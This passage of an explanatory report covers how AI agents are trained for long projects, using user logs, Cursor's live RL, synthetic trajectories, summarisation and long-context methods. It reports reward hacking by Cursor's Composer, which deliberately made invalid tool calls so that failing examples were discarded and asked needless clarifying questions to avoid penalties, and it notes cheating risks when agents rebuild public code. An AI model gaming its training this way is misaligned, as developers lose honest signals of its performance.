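On tasks the model still failed, an AI judge rated its efficiency 34.5% higher than with plain imitation, partly because it made fewer pointless retries. This is some of the best evidence so far that logs can teach a model to drop a failing approach, as the engineer needed to do on day 7. One reason may be that users complain about situations the agent created, much as the expert in DAgger responds to situations the learner created. But the conversations averaged only about four exchanges. All the methods also used the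 same logs, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the model was than one trained without them.

A model can also learn from logs to simulate the user. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) used SWE-chat to learn how developers respond to agents, then generated new training conversations with the help of a simulated user. *SWE-Together* (2026) turned sessions that developers donated into a test of how agents work with people.

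### Cursor's training on live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its models on how customers respond to them. Its autocomplete model handles more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it with RL on which suggestions people accept or reject. The company later did the same with its coding agent, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains that Cursor can collect billions of tokens of use, convert users' reactions into rewards, and release an updated model about every five hours.

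In a comparison with live users, this increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13%. Composer also learned to exploit the training setup. At first Cursor threw out examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make one deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which can make a model look careful, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems.

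The five-hour cycle suits short tasks. Jackson and colleagues want feedback on the current version of the model, because feedback on an older version is harder to learn from, and most users currently respond to an edit within an hour. With a new version every five hours, a three-week project would span about a hundred versions, so the model that made the early decisions would be long out of date by the time the outcome was known. The company is adapting its method to longer tasks, which it expects to bring less frequent but clearer feedback because users will be judging a complete result.

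### Who may train on what

AI companies generally treat personal and business accounts differently. Anthropic may train on chats and coding sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans if the user allows it, under terms that took effect in autumn 2025. heise online's *Opt-out required* describes this as an opt-out system and notes that Anthropic's competitors already trained on consumer chats. Anthropic keeps the data for up to five years if the user agrees and for 30 days otherwise. Anthropic's *Data policies* rule out training on code and prompts from business customers unless they opt in.

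Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has used data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans for training unless users opt out. The data includes which suggestions people accepted or changed and how they moved between files. GitHub excludes business and enterprise accounts. It may share the data with Microsoft, its owner, but not with outside model providers. OpenAI and Google also treated personal and business data differently in 2025. OpenAI could train on personal ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, but by default it didn't train on business or API data. Google trained on personal Gemini chats, depending on the user's settings, but not on those of business Workspace customers without permission.

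These rules make many of the most useful logs unavailable for training, because teams that spend weeks on a project often use business accounts. A provider can still use its own staff's logs. GitHub says that training on data from Microsoft employees made users more likely to accept Copilot's suggestions.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have also long restricted the use of their models' outputs to develop competing models. A company that keeps its own Claude Code logs may therefore not be allowed to sell them to a rival of Anthropic for training, even if it owns the code. Public datasets such as SWE-chat raise the same issue, since about 69% of its sessions come from Claude Code. It is less clear whether the restriction binds someone who downloads such a dataset without having agreed to the provider's terms.

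### Whether wider use will fill the gap

The argument that the shortage will solve itself is based partly on the number of logs. If one in 10,000 of the conversations in Microsoft's logs belonged to a project lasting several weeks, there would be 1,350 such conversations, more than the thousand recordings that would cost about $30 million to commission. Every year, agents also become able to work for longer, so their logs should get longer too. The Qwen team expects a "data flywheel" of the kind Goldberg described in robotics.

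Longer logs may contain less human judgment. In SWE-chat, the share of sessions in which agents wrote almost all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users changed their goal partway through 4.6% of those sessions, compared with 8.0% of the others (a language model assigned these labels, so the figures are approximate). Claude Code stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns. Users still object after about 46% of their prompts, regardless of how much of the code the agent writes. But if an agent works alone for a week, a model trained on its log will mostly learn how that agent behaved.

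People also tend to give agents work they expect them to finish. Under the simplest version of METR's formula (β = 1), an agent with a 40-hour time horizon would complete a self-contained 120-hour task about one time in four. Few people would hand over three weeks' work with that chance of success, and those who did might finish it themselves, outside the log. Logs would therefore be scarce for tasks of the lengths where agents most need examples.

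Some collections also leave out failed sessions. A SWE-chat user who abandons everything an agent produced has nothing to commit, so the session never reaches the dataset. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 30% of all sessions were missing for this reason and would have scored zero, the average success rating would fall from 73 to 51 out of 100. AgentLogs and the providers' logs don't have this gap, but they can still miss failures that nobody noticed.

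The public supply of logs does not always grow. The number of sessions in SWE-chat more than tripled between April and September 2026, but Richards and colleagues found that daily sessions in the much larger AgentLogs collection fell from about 3,000 in early April to 840 by September. Developers may have moved to other agents, whose logs only the provider can see.

The providers will probably accumulate many long records of software projects this way, since people already use agents for much of the work and often correct them. This is less likely to happen soon in fields where agents do badly, because people there have little reason to give an agent a month-long project until it has learned to run one some other way.

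## Generating long trajectories with AI models

Developers can invent month-long projects and have a strong model work on them, rather than wait for people to hand such projects to agents. Many research groups published ways of doing this in 2026, mostly to train small open models. Their results give a fair idea of how far synthetic trajectories can replace records of human work.

### From a task to a trained model

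Most of these methods share five steps, each of which makes long trajectories harder to get. The developer obtains a task, builds an environment to run it in, has a strong model (the teacher) attempt it, filters the attempts, and fine-tunes another model (the student) on those that remain.

A task is only useful if the developer can tell whether the agent finished it. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) describes RepoFactory, which creates long tasks by hiding the code of a public Python project. A model writes a specification, an agent rebuilds the whole project from it, and the project's own tests grade the result. RepoFactory only uses projects under 40,000 lines to limit the cost of rebuilding them.

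The task environment has to work offline and start fresh for each attempt, so RepoFactory also excludes projects that need outside services or special hardware. A cheaper option is to have a model invent the result of every command. Zeng and colleagues did this for their simulated programmers, and warn that a trajectory made entirely this way may contain a lot of hallucination. In a long project, an invented test result on day 3 could make all the later work pointless.

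The teacher model then has to complete the project successfully. RepoFactory's teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, passed every test in 23.0% of attempts at the smallest fifth of projects and 13.4% of attempts at the largest fifth. The rate would probably be far lower for a project with 5,000 steps.

Filtering makes the shortage worse. RepoFactory made five attempts at each of 10,159 projects and kept 10,947 of the roughly 50,800 resulting trajectories, which covered only 5,577 projects. The projects that dropped out were probably harder than average. The remaining trajectories must also fit within the token limit for training the student model, and stated limits range from about 32,000 to 262,000 tokens.

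### SERA and loose checking

The filter usually runs a project's tests, which rules out code without good tests. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, found a way around this. They pick a random function in a codebase and tell the teacher that it has a certain kind of bug, which may not be true. The teacher looks around and changes something. A model then writes up the change as a pull request, and the teacher tries to reproduce it from that description alone. The score for the second attempt is

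r = (changed lines that appear in both attempts) / (changed lines in the first attempt)

The method works on any code and produced over 200,000 trajectories from 121 codebases. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 of them raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 24.4% to 49.5%. The researchers estimate that about $2,000 of computing was enough to beat earlier fully open models.

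Even this loose check turned out to be unnecessary, because students trained on attempts with r = 0, which reproduced none of the original change, did about as well as students trained on perfect reproductions. The comparison went up to 7,400 examples, and the differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066), so there may be a small effect. Shen and colleagues suggest that even a wrong fix shows how to find the relevant code and turn an intention into an edit.

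The teacher's written reasoning mattered much more. When the researchers deleted it and kept only the tool calls, the student's score fell from 41% to 23%. This suggests that git histories and silent screen recordings may be poor project records, because they also leave out the reasoning.

SERA's trajectories are short, though, with a limit of 115 steps that attempts rarely reach. On a task this size, an agent can do nearly everything well and still get the fix wrong. A three-week project is more likely to fail because of one bad decision, and training a model to copy that decision would do more harm. Shen and colleagues also expect checking to matter more once a student model has learned the basic skills.

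### SWE-Trail and the use of earlier attempts

Repeated attempts at the same task bring diminishing returns. In *SWE-Trail*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model attempt 300 bug reports five times each. One attempt per bug solved 58 bugs on average, a second solved 13 more, and the fifth added only three. When all five attempts at a bug failed, they had mostly changed the same files.

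SWE-Trail uses the earlier attempts to decide where to put extra effort into a new one. In every failed attempt at one bug, the agent had made an edit and then kept reading code without running the tests, so the system checks for that situation. When it recurs, the agent proposes several next actions, and the system tries two of them for a few steps from the same starting point. It keeps the one that makes better progress and deletes the other from the record. The agent never sees the earlier attempts.

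The researchers used several methods to collect trajectories, 1,500 with each, and trained a 124-billion-parameter model on each set, including the failed trajectories. The scores are percentages averaged over three training runs.

| How the trajectories were collected | Successful attempts | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 292 | 63.33 | 41.22 |
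| SWE-Trail without earlier attempts | 329 | 63.44 | 41.95 |
| SWE-Trail with earlier attempts | 345 | 65.67 | 42.82 |
| Lessons from earlier attempts shown to the agent | not given | 62.00 | 38.44 |

The gains are modest. All three runs with SWE-Trail's full method beat all three with independent attempts, but the full method's advantage over SWE-Trail without history could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for that advantage on Multilingual runs from −0.2 to 4.6 points.

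In the last row, the student has to imitate decisions that relied on advice it can't see. A similar problem arises when researchers write trajectories backwards from a known fix. *AgentOmnia* (2026) risks this problem because it gives agents task-specific guidance while they generate training data. Removing the advice from the record afterwards doesn't reliably solve it. When Li and colleagues tried this, one score went up and the other went down.

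SWE-Trail can only compare options whose results show within a few steps. On day 7 of the note-taking project, it could have tried both checking the laptops' clocks and questioning the design. A few steps might show that the clocks were fine, but not that a rewrite would prove useful a week later.

### The longest trajectories so far

SWE-Trail's trajectories average about 40 actions, and other groups have aimed for longer ones. In *DeNovoSWE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 4,818 tasks like RepoFactory's, in which an agent recreates a whole project from its documentation. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models research professional problems in 25 fields and turn them into tasks for an agent working at a command line.

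Similar pipelines exist for office work. *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) starts from real public files, such as spreadsheets and engineering drawings, and uses a model to invent a workplace request around them. *WorkRover* (He, Wang et al., 2026) generates office workspaces with files and applications, and fine-tunes a model on 30,115 successful trajectories. *CoworkEnv* (2026) creates workplaces with several connected services, where the agent sometimes has to investigate a problem without taking forbidden actions.

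The longest runs come from Microsoft's *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (Ge, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which simulates 1,000 office computers, each with about 112 files that fit an invented owner. One model sets about a month's worth of goals and invents five or six colleagues, who hold private information. An agent, usually Claude Sonnet 4.6, then plays the owner. It plans each week, works one day at a time, and reads colleagues' replies the next morning.

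| Source | Trajectories | Steps in each | Token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | over 200,000 | up to 115 | 32,768 in training |
| Li and colleagues | 1,500 | 40 (mean) | not given |
| Zou and colleagues | 2,852 | 53 (mean) | 262,144 in training |
| *From Repositories to Training Environments* | 10,947 | 64 (median) | not given |
| Zhao and colleagues | about 11,000 | not given | 131,072 in training |
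| Zhu and colleagues | 20,000 | not given | 256,000 at a time, with automatic compaction |
| Ge and colleagues | 1,000 | 2,272 (mean) | not given |

Ranking the tasks by human time gives a different order. The typical RepoFactory project has 4,200 lines of code. At 200 finished lines a day, a person would need about 21 working days to write it, which is longer than the note-taking feature took. The agent finishes in 64 steps because it can write a whole file at once. The specification also lists the public interfaces the agent must build, so the agent has little to learn about what users want. A task can therefore take a person a month without requiring a model to make many of the decisions that make a month-long project hard to run.

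In Ge and colleagues' simulations, the figure of "a month" is a model's estimate. We can roughly check it against GDPval, a set of office tasks that take professionals about seven hours on average. The same kind of agent takes 17 minutes on a GDPval task and 8.59 hours on a simulation, or 30 times as long. If human time scaled the same way, a simulation would represent about 210 hours of work. But a simulation requires only 2.5 times as many deliverables, and if human time scaled with deliverables, it would represent about 18 hours.

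Each simulated workday is a separate session of around 110 steps, about the length of daVinci-Agency's trajectories. The sessions are linked only by the files, messages and activity log that the agent leaves for itself. This reasonably imitates how people return to work each morning, and it could be good practice in leaving useful notes.

Nobody has yet trained a model's weights on these runs. Ge and colleagues had a model write a report on what went well and badly in each of 900 simulations, and condensed the reports into written advice for each occupation. With the advice, an agent's average score on 100 new simulations rose from 61.6% to 68.6%. The agent with advice also did better on GDPval, where a judge preferred its work on 105 tasks and the unaided agent's on 67. So lessons from the long runs carry over to other tasks, at least when they are summarized.

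### Students rarely catch up with their teachers

A student model learns from what its teacher managed to do, so it should end up weaker. The published scores are consistent with this. All are percentages except the last row, which is an average over three office tests.

| Training data | Test | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 24.4 | 49.5 | 60.8 |
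| Zhao and colleagues | BeyondSWE-Doc2Repo | 43.8 | 50.0 | 56.6 |
| *From Repositories to Training Environments* | NL2Repo-Bench | 23.8 | 46.4 | 55.9 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Office tests | 18.7 | 31.0 | 37.8 |

Training closed 50% to 70% of the gap between the students and their teachers. The students are much smaller, so part of the remaining gap may come from model size rather than the data. Shen and colleagues trained a student on 8,000 trajectories from a single codebase, Django. It scored 52.2% on Django bugs and its teacher scored 51.2%, a difference within the noise.

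Repeated attempts also give a student better examples than the teacher's average work. A teacher that succeeds 20% of the time has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and a student that learned all of those successes could beat the teacher's 20%. This doesn't help with projects the teacher never finishes. Shen and colleagues think reinforcement learning may be the only way for a company that already has the strongest model to improve further.

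### Long tasks made of unrelated parts

A task can be long merely because it has many parts. RepoFactory tries to avoid this by revising each task to raise a score,

Q = A × C × S

where A is 1 if the grader accepts the original code and rejects an empty project, and 0 otherwise. S increases with the amount of code and the number of outside libraries. C measures how connected the code is:

C = R / N²

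N is the number of functions, and R is the number of pairs in which one function can reach the other through a chain of calls, including each function paired with itself. In a project with 300 functions that never call one another, C is 300/90,000, or about 0.003. RepoFactory prioritizes raising C when it is below 0.01. The threshold is low, since any project with 100 functions or fewer meets it even if none of them call one another.

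Students trained on the revised tasks scored 46.4% on NL2Repo-Bench, compared with 41.3% for students trained on unrevised ones. The revisions also repaired broken tasks and made small ones larger, so it isn't clear how much the connections helped. Even when the code is connected, the agent may never have to reconsider an early choice if the specification lays out in advance how the parts fit together.

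Zou and colleagues think that the people or models that build a task often do the interesting part themselves. For example, a task may ask for a core function that the supplied files already contain, so the agent only has to change one number. Zou and colleagues therefore have an independent agent attempt each new task. They compare what it did with what the task was meant to require, put back the missing work, and then add requirements that depend on earlier results.

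In half of the new trajectories, the longest chain of actions linked by terminal feedback had at least 25 steps. In other public datasets for the same kind of work, entire trajectories averaged between 4 and 16 steps. Training on the new trajectories raised a 27-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 41.6% to 55.8%. Another model, trained from the same base on more than ten times as many trajectories, reached 52.8%.

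### Lucky runs, cheating and faulty graders

A filter that checks only the final result also keeps trajectories that succeeded by luck. Suppose a teacher model chooses a careful plan half the time and a reckless one otherwise, and that careful plans succeed 60% of the time and reckless ones 10%. One in seven of the trajectories kept for training would then follow the reckless plan. He et al. add that failed attempts often contain useful steps, while successful attempts contain pointless steps.

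Cheating is a particular risk when an agent rebuilds public software, because the original is online. Zhao and colleagues delete the project's git history and any leftover copies of the code, block the usual download commands, and have a model check the trajectories for cheating methods they didn't foresee.

The graders are often wrong. Only 49.8% of the office tasks that He and colleagues generated passed validation at first. Automatic repairs raised this to 74.8%, and the share of valid graders from 70% to 87%. Zhu and colleagues have an agent attempt each task, then ask a model whether the agent, the task or the marking scheme caused each lost mark. The first versions had about 2.6 faults in an average of 42 criteria. After three rounds of repairs, the model found none, though it could have missed some.

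Stricter filtering doesn't clearly help. When Zhao and colleagues kept only trajectories that passed at least 95% of the tests, their student scored 48.1%. With a threshold of 60% it scored 48.8%, because more of the hard projects survived. The best result, 50.0%, came from requiring 90% on the easiest projects and only 60% on the hardest. These differences are small, but they are in the same direction as SERA's. At present, losing the hard examples seems to lower scores about as much as letting in some bad ones.

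### Scripted colleagues and staged mistakes

Simulated people tend to be easier to work with than real ones. In the 2025 paper *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous and colleagues trained a model on real users' messages to write as people do. GPT-4o's success rate in coding and maths conversations was 57.4% when this model played the user, compared with 74.6% when an ordinary AI assistant did. The experiment simulated users rather than colleagues, but simulated colleagues are probably easier to work with too, since developers train assistants to be clear and cooperative. AgentOmnia tries to counter this by simulating people with varied habits who only partly explain what they want.

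Ge et al. give their simulated coworkers distinct personalities, some of them awkward. One manager ignores long emails, and a junior employee makes mistakes with units. But the agent can read these descriptions. In the published example, its plan for the first week already includes a Thursday email about three figures in the wrong units, in a spreadsheet it apparently hadn't received yet. It probably inferred this from the description. The agent and its coworkers also exchange only about 31 messages in the whole month.

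On day 3 of the note-taking project, nobody knew that a colleague would report complaints on day 8. A simulation can include a surprise like this, but the agent learns nothing about coping with surprises if it has seen the planned events in advance.

Unplanned mistakes are more useful, and long attempts contain many. Zhao and colleagues leave failed tool calls in the training data but don't penalise the student for failing to predict them, so it learns to respond to the errors without learning to make them. This works for mistakes that the software reports immediately, but not for one like the engineer's choice of design on day 2.

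There is some evidence that synthetic trajectories can teach a model to question its own approach. Zou and colleagues gave their model and the base model 12 hours each to reconstruct a 3D scene from several viewpoints. The base model stopped after 12 minutes, having judged its score on a test it had devised to be good enough. The trained model kept going, tested its result by leaving out one viewpoint at a time, found gaps, and changed its method. Its final score was 27% higher. The researchers chose this case as one of several to present, so it may not be typical. However, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) found in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* that longer examples made agents persist for too long.

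### Model collapse

Training models on other models' output might also make them worse over time. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., Nature, 2024) demonstrated this by fine-tuning a small language model on Wikipedia text, having it write a training set for the next model, and repeating the process. Each generation lost some of the rarer content, and the later ones produced repetitive nonsense. The decline was much smaller when 10% of the original text was kept in every round.

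Rare behaviours disappear because a finite sample can miss them. Suppose that in 1% of projects, an engineer abandons a half-built design. A set of 200 records has about a 13% chance of containing no such case (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). A model that learns only from those records won't produce the behaviour, so a model trained on its output can't learn it either.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, that developers don't throw away their old data. If each generation's output joins the existing data instead of replacing it, the damage stays limited. They proved this for linear regression. Let E be the expected error of a model fitted to real data alone. After n rounds, the error is

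- nE if each round replaces the data
- at most (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)E, which is always below 1.65E, if the data accumulate

The k-th batch makes up 1/k of the accumulated data, so its contribution to the error shrinks as 1/k². Experiments with language models, images and molecules showed the same pattern.

Later work has complicated both results. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob and colleagues analysed a mathematical setting in which even one synthetic example per thousand can stop larger training sets from improving a model. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan and colleagues let the data accumulate but trained each model on a sample of fixed size. Performance fell further than when models trained on all the data, but then levelled off. *Beyond Model Collapse*, by Feng and colleagues, is the most relevant to agents. It found that discarding bad synthetic examples can prevent the decline,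 even when the checker makes mistakes.

Agent trajectories have an external checker when they run against real software. Test results and error messages also come from outside the model, so each trajectory contains some information the model didn't generate. A collapse like the one in Shumailov and colleagues' experiment therefore looks unlikely for bug fixing.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' remedy for model collapse offers less protection when models are trained on long projects, because it requires adding synthetic data to real data, and hardly any real project records exist. Keeping Wikipedia in the training mixture will preserve a model's knowledge of history, but not its knowledge of how to run a project, because Wikipedia doesn't show that.

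Tests also don't measure how varied the examples are, only whether the work is correct. A thousand agents could pass by making the same safe choices, and none of their trajectories would show an agent rescuing a failing plan. Some of this narrowing appears in SWE-Trail's data after a single round. On 93 of the 198 bugs that Li and colleagues could compare, all the failed attempts changed exactly the same files.

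The simulated offices are the most exposed to this problem, because a model often writes the goals, the colleagues' replies and the marking scheme as well as doing the work. Zhu and colleagues limit it by never letting the repairs alter the real files at the centre of each task. Those files keep the facts realistic, but they are finished documents, so they show little of how anyone managed the work.

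## Training on records too long for a model to read at once

A developer that obtained a thousand good project records would still have difficulty training a model on them. The full record of a month's work is longer than any leading model's context window, and as a text gets longer, the computing needed to train on it eventually grows much faster than its length.

### How many tokens a month takes

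A month of full-time work is about 160 hours. If someone talked the whole time at 150 words a minute, the transcript would be 1.44 million words, or about 1.9 million tokens. One screenshot a second would add 576 million tokens at 1,000 tokens each, which is a reasonable guess. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, Gemini models cut large images into tiles of 768 by 768 pixels and count 258 tokens for each, so a full-HD screen would need about six tiles, or 1,500 tokens.

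The table compares other ways of recording the same month. The estimate for the agent log is based on the note-taking project's pace, about 5,000 steps in 120 hours, and daVinci-Agency's average of roughly 730 tokens per tool call. The compressed video uses the encoder that Standard Intelligence built for its computer-use agent.

| Record of 160 hours | Tokens | Million-token windows |
|---|---|---|
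| Transcript of continuous speech | 1.9 million | 2 |
| Agent log | 4.9 million | 5 |
| Audio, at Google's rate | 18 million | 18 |
| Compressed screen video | 96 million | 96 |
| Video, at Google's standard rate | 151 million | 151 |
| One screenshot a second | 576 million | 576 |

The usual limit on a model's context window is now about a million tokens. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a window of 1,048,576 tokens for input and output combined. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million for Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

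Companies rarely disclose how long their training examples are. The longest limit reported for the open agents trained on synthetic trajectories is 262,000 tokens, which would hold only about a seventh of the transcript.

The price of reading isn't the obstacle. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page quotes $8 per million input tokens. At that rate, reading the transcript once would cost about $15 and reading the screenshots about $4,600, compared with about $40,000 to record the month.

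Most of those screenshots would be nearly identical, so a developer could drop the bulk of them. Google offers a mode in which the model loads only the parts of a video it needs to answer a question, which might reduce an hour-long lecture from 1.08 million tokens to 108,000. That works well when the question is known, but a developer trimming a project record has to decide what to drop without knowing which detail will explain a decision two weeks later.

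### What a long sequence costs

A standard language model compares each token with every earlier token. This is called full attention, and for a text of n tokens it takes about n²/2 comparisons in each attention layer. A record a thousand times longer therefore needs about a million times as many comparisons.

For short texts this hardly matters, because most of the computing goes into operations that grow only in proportion to length. For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, a rough count for reading a text once is

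operations ≈ 2Pn + 2Ldn²

where P is the number of parameters, L is the number of layers, and d is the width of the model (how many numbers represent each token inside it). With 32 billion parameters, 64 layers and a width of 5,120, the two terms are equal at about 98,000 tokens. For the month's transcript the second term is 20 times the first, and for the screenshots it is almost 6,000 times.

Memory is the next problem, because calculating the changes to a model's parameters requires intermediate results for every token. Suppose training stores only one vector per token at each layer, in two-byte numbers, and recomputes the rest when needed. The model above would then need about 0.66 megabytes per token, or 1.3 terabytes for the transcript. That would fill sixteen chips with 80 gigabytes each before anything else was stored.

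Fewer long examples also fit in each update to the model. If an update uses four million tokens, it can include 125 examples of 32,000 tokens but only two month-long transcripts. Two projects are a poor sample of how projects go, so each update would be noisier.

Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons. *Gemma 4*, a primer on Google's open models of that name, describes layers in which each token looks back only at the nearest w tokens, so the number of comparisons grows with nw instead of n². With w at 1,000, such a layer would make about a thousandth as many comparisons for the transcript. But Gemma 4 also includes layers with full attention, because otherwise information from day 2 could reach day 9 only by passing through many tokens in between. If one layer in six keeps full attention, the total number of comparisons falls by less than a factor of six and still grows with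 the square of the length.

Splitting the sequence across chips solves the memory problem. Each chip holds one stretch of the text, and the chips exchange intermediate results so that every token can still attend to all earlier ones. This keeps the whole record, but it doesn't reduce the number of comparisons between tokens, and exchanging data between chips takes time.

A model that can read a long text may still use it badly. *Select-TTT* (2026) cites benchmark studies in which models used far less context than their advertised windows allow. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) cites work in which performance fell as the context grew, even though the relevant information was still there.

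### KLong and overlapping pieces

The simplest way around the limit is to split the record into shorter pieces. *KLong* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with trajectories of an AI agent reproducing machine-learning research, a task that can take over 12 hours to run.

The researchers first built a pipeline called Research-Factory to produce tasks. A search agent collected papers from three leading conferences over the previous five years, and a filter kept the better and more influential ones. A second agent read each paper together with its official code and wrote a detailed marking scheme. The pipeline blacklisted the official code so that agents couldn't copy it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept thousands of trajectories that scored well.

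These were too long for the student model, a version of GLM-4.5-Air with 106 billion parameters. The researchers cut each one into pieces of the form

piece i = (p, steps tᵢ to tᵢ + L − 1)

where p is the opening of the trajectory, with the task description and the reading of the paper, and L is the number of steps that still fit. Every piece starts with the same p, and neighbouring pieces overlap so that the student sees some of what led up to each step.

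Splitting the 1.9-million-token transcript into pieces of 100,000 tokens, each with 20,000 for the opening and 10,000 of overlap, would produce 28 pieces. Attention would need about a thirteenth as many comparisons as it would for the whole transcript.

After this training, the student averaged 733 turns and 8.9 hours per task, up from 115 turns and 1.5 hours. The researchers then applied RL in stages, stopping each attempt after two hours at first, then four, and finally six. They cut these attempts into pieces too. The scores are averages over the 20 papers in PaperBench, a test of reproducing research.

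| Training | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General fine-tuning only | 38.63 |
| Adding the split trajectories | 55.92 |
| Adding RL with a two-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Extending the limit to four hours | 58.65 |
| Extending the limit to six hours | 62.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, the teacher | 69.75 |

Imitation closed 56% of the gap to the teacher, which is typical of synthetic trajectories, and RL raised that to 77%. The finished model also outscored Kimi K2 Thinking (51.31), an open model roughly ten times its size.

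The gain from RL is less certain than the gain from imitation. Scores for single PaperBench papers moved a lot between stages (one went from 42.57 to 1.30 and back to 35.79), and the final model did better than the imitation-only one on 14 papers and worse on six. A judge model also graded the code by reading it without running it, so some of the improvement could be in writing code that looks right. RL helped only slightly on other benchmarks. The model solved ten more of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, one more of 48 tasks on a terminal test and eight more of 300 on a security test. In 22 machine-learning competitions, the number of entries that beat the median rose from five to six.

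KLong still shows that a model can learn to work for hundreds of turns without ever seeing a whole trajectory during training. The method suits its task particularly well because the paper defines a goal that never changes. Applied to the note-taking feature, it would pin the original request to the top of every piece, including those after day 8, when the team had replaced that goal with one about phones. A piece that began on day 9 would show the engineer deleting four days of work, but the lost paragraph explaining the deletion would be in an earlier piece.

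### Training a model to summarise its own work

Summaries can carry such reasons forward. When an agent's context is nearly full, it summarizes the work so far, and the software replaces the old text with the summary. Developers call this compaction. Many agent products already use it, but until recently models received little training in writing the summaries.

The quality of the summaries makes a large difference. *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) had one model work on a set of bug reports, using summaries written either by itself or by other models. It fixed 55.5% of the bugs with the best summariser, 50.5% with its own summaries, and 49.0% with the worst summariser.

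They then used RL to train models to do both jobs. An agent could use 80,000 tokens at a time and summarise up to three times. After each summary, it kept only that summary and its last two turns. If the final fix passed, training reinforced the summaries as well as the actions. For comparison, they also used RL to train another copy of the model with a single window of 160,000 tokens and no summaries. The table gives the percentage of bugs fixed in a sample of 200 from SWE-bench Verified.

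| Training | Tested with summaries | Tested with one 160,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 59.8 | 59.5 |
| RL in a 160,000-token window | 62.8 | 64.0 |
| RL with summaries | 66.4 | 61.8 |

The model trained on summaries did best and also led on Terminal-Bench 2.0, scoring 26.2% against 22.1% for the long-window model. Its advantage may come partly from having more room, since four stretches of 80,000 tokens total 320,000. But room alone doesn't explain it, because an untrained model gained hardly anything from being allowed to summarise instead of having the long window. During training, the summaries became longer and more detailed, whereas they became shorter in a version that didn't reinforce them. Z.ai has since used the method to train GLM-5.2, a 750-billion-parameter model.

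Rewarding a summary for the final result is a blunt instrument, since a good summary may precede a bad edit. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, add a more direct signal. A good summary, they reason, should leave the agent behaving as it would have with the full history. They measure the distortion a summary causes as

D = Σ KL( π(· | summary) ‖ π(· | full history) )

where π is the model's probabilities for the next token, KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and the sum runs over the tokens of the agent's later actions. Training rewards summaries with a low D and also nudges the later actions towards what the model would have done with the full history. With a 4-billion-parameter model and a 32,000-token limit, this raised scores by 4.6 points on a search test and 4.3 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with RL on task results alone.

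Jiang and colleagues measure D only until the next summary. If a detail first matters after that, this signal doesn't reward the summary for including it, though the final result may still do so. In the note-taking project, a summary written on day 6 could safely leave out the two designs the engineer rejected on day 2 because nobody needed them that afternoon, but by day 9 merging was the answer.

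*SumOne* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate summariser without judging which parts of the history are relevant. The method hides random parts of the original history and rewards summaries that let another model fill in the gaps, with a penalty for length. Compared with keeping everything, this cut the estimated cost of running an agent by 78% on a search test and 75% on SWE-bench Verified, with drops in score of 0.04. This training gives the summariser no particular incentive to drop the rejected designs, or to keep them over a list of file names.

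Training can also make a model's summaries worse. *FoldAct* (2025) describes a cycle in which summaries leave out critical information, rewards fall, and the weakened model writes even worse summaries.

Losses also add up over a long project. With a 32,000-token limit, an agent would have to summarise the month's transcript at least 60 times. If a detail has a 98% chance of surviving each summary, it has about a 30% chance of surviving all 60 (0.98^60 ≈ 0.3). With a million-token window, the agent would need only two or three summaries and the detail would have about a 95% chance of surviving, so larger windows help even when they can't hold the whole project.

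*ReSum* (2025) used RL for this training because expert examples of working from summaries would be costly to collect. Developers have so far got good results without any record of how people summarise a project to themselves.

### Notes and changing weights

An agent can also write notes to a file at any time and reread them later. Notes don't need to be rewritten repeatedly, as a summary does, so they keep details that a summary might lose. If the engineer's notes from day 2 list three designs and the reason for choosing one, all of that will still be in the file on day 9.

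Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused over millions of tokens and improves its work by using its own notes. In the card game Slay the Spire, a memory file helped it three times as much as it helped the earlier Opus 4.8. Both models had the same kind of file, so the difference must lie in how well they used it. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 can run loosely defined engineering work for days, which suggests that an agent doesn't need its whole history in view. These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and the company doesn't say how much of the skill comes from training specifically on note-taking.

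Notes contain only what people and agents thought worth keeping at the time, so they can omit things that matter later. The agent also has to think of checking them, and an engineer investigating a fault in the laptops' clocks has no particular reason to reread a page about rejected designs.

A more radical approach stores the past in the model's own parameters. In test-time training, the model keeps learning while it reads. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) gives the basic rule as

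Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ − η ∇ℓₜ(Wₜ₋₁)

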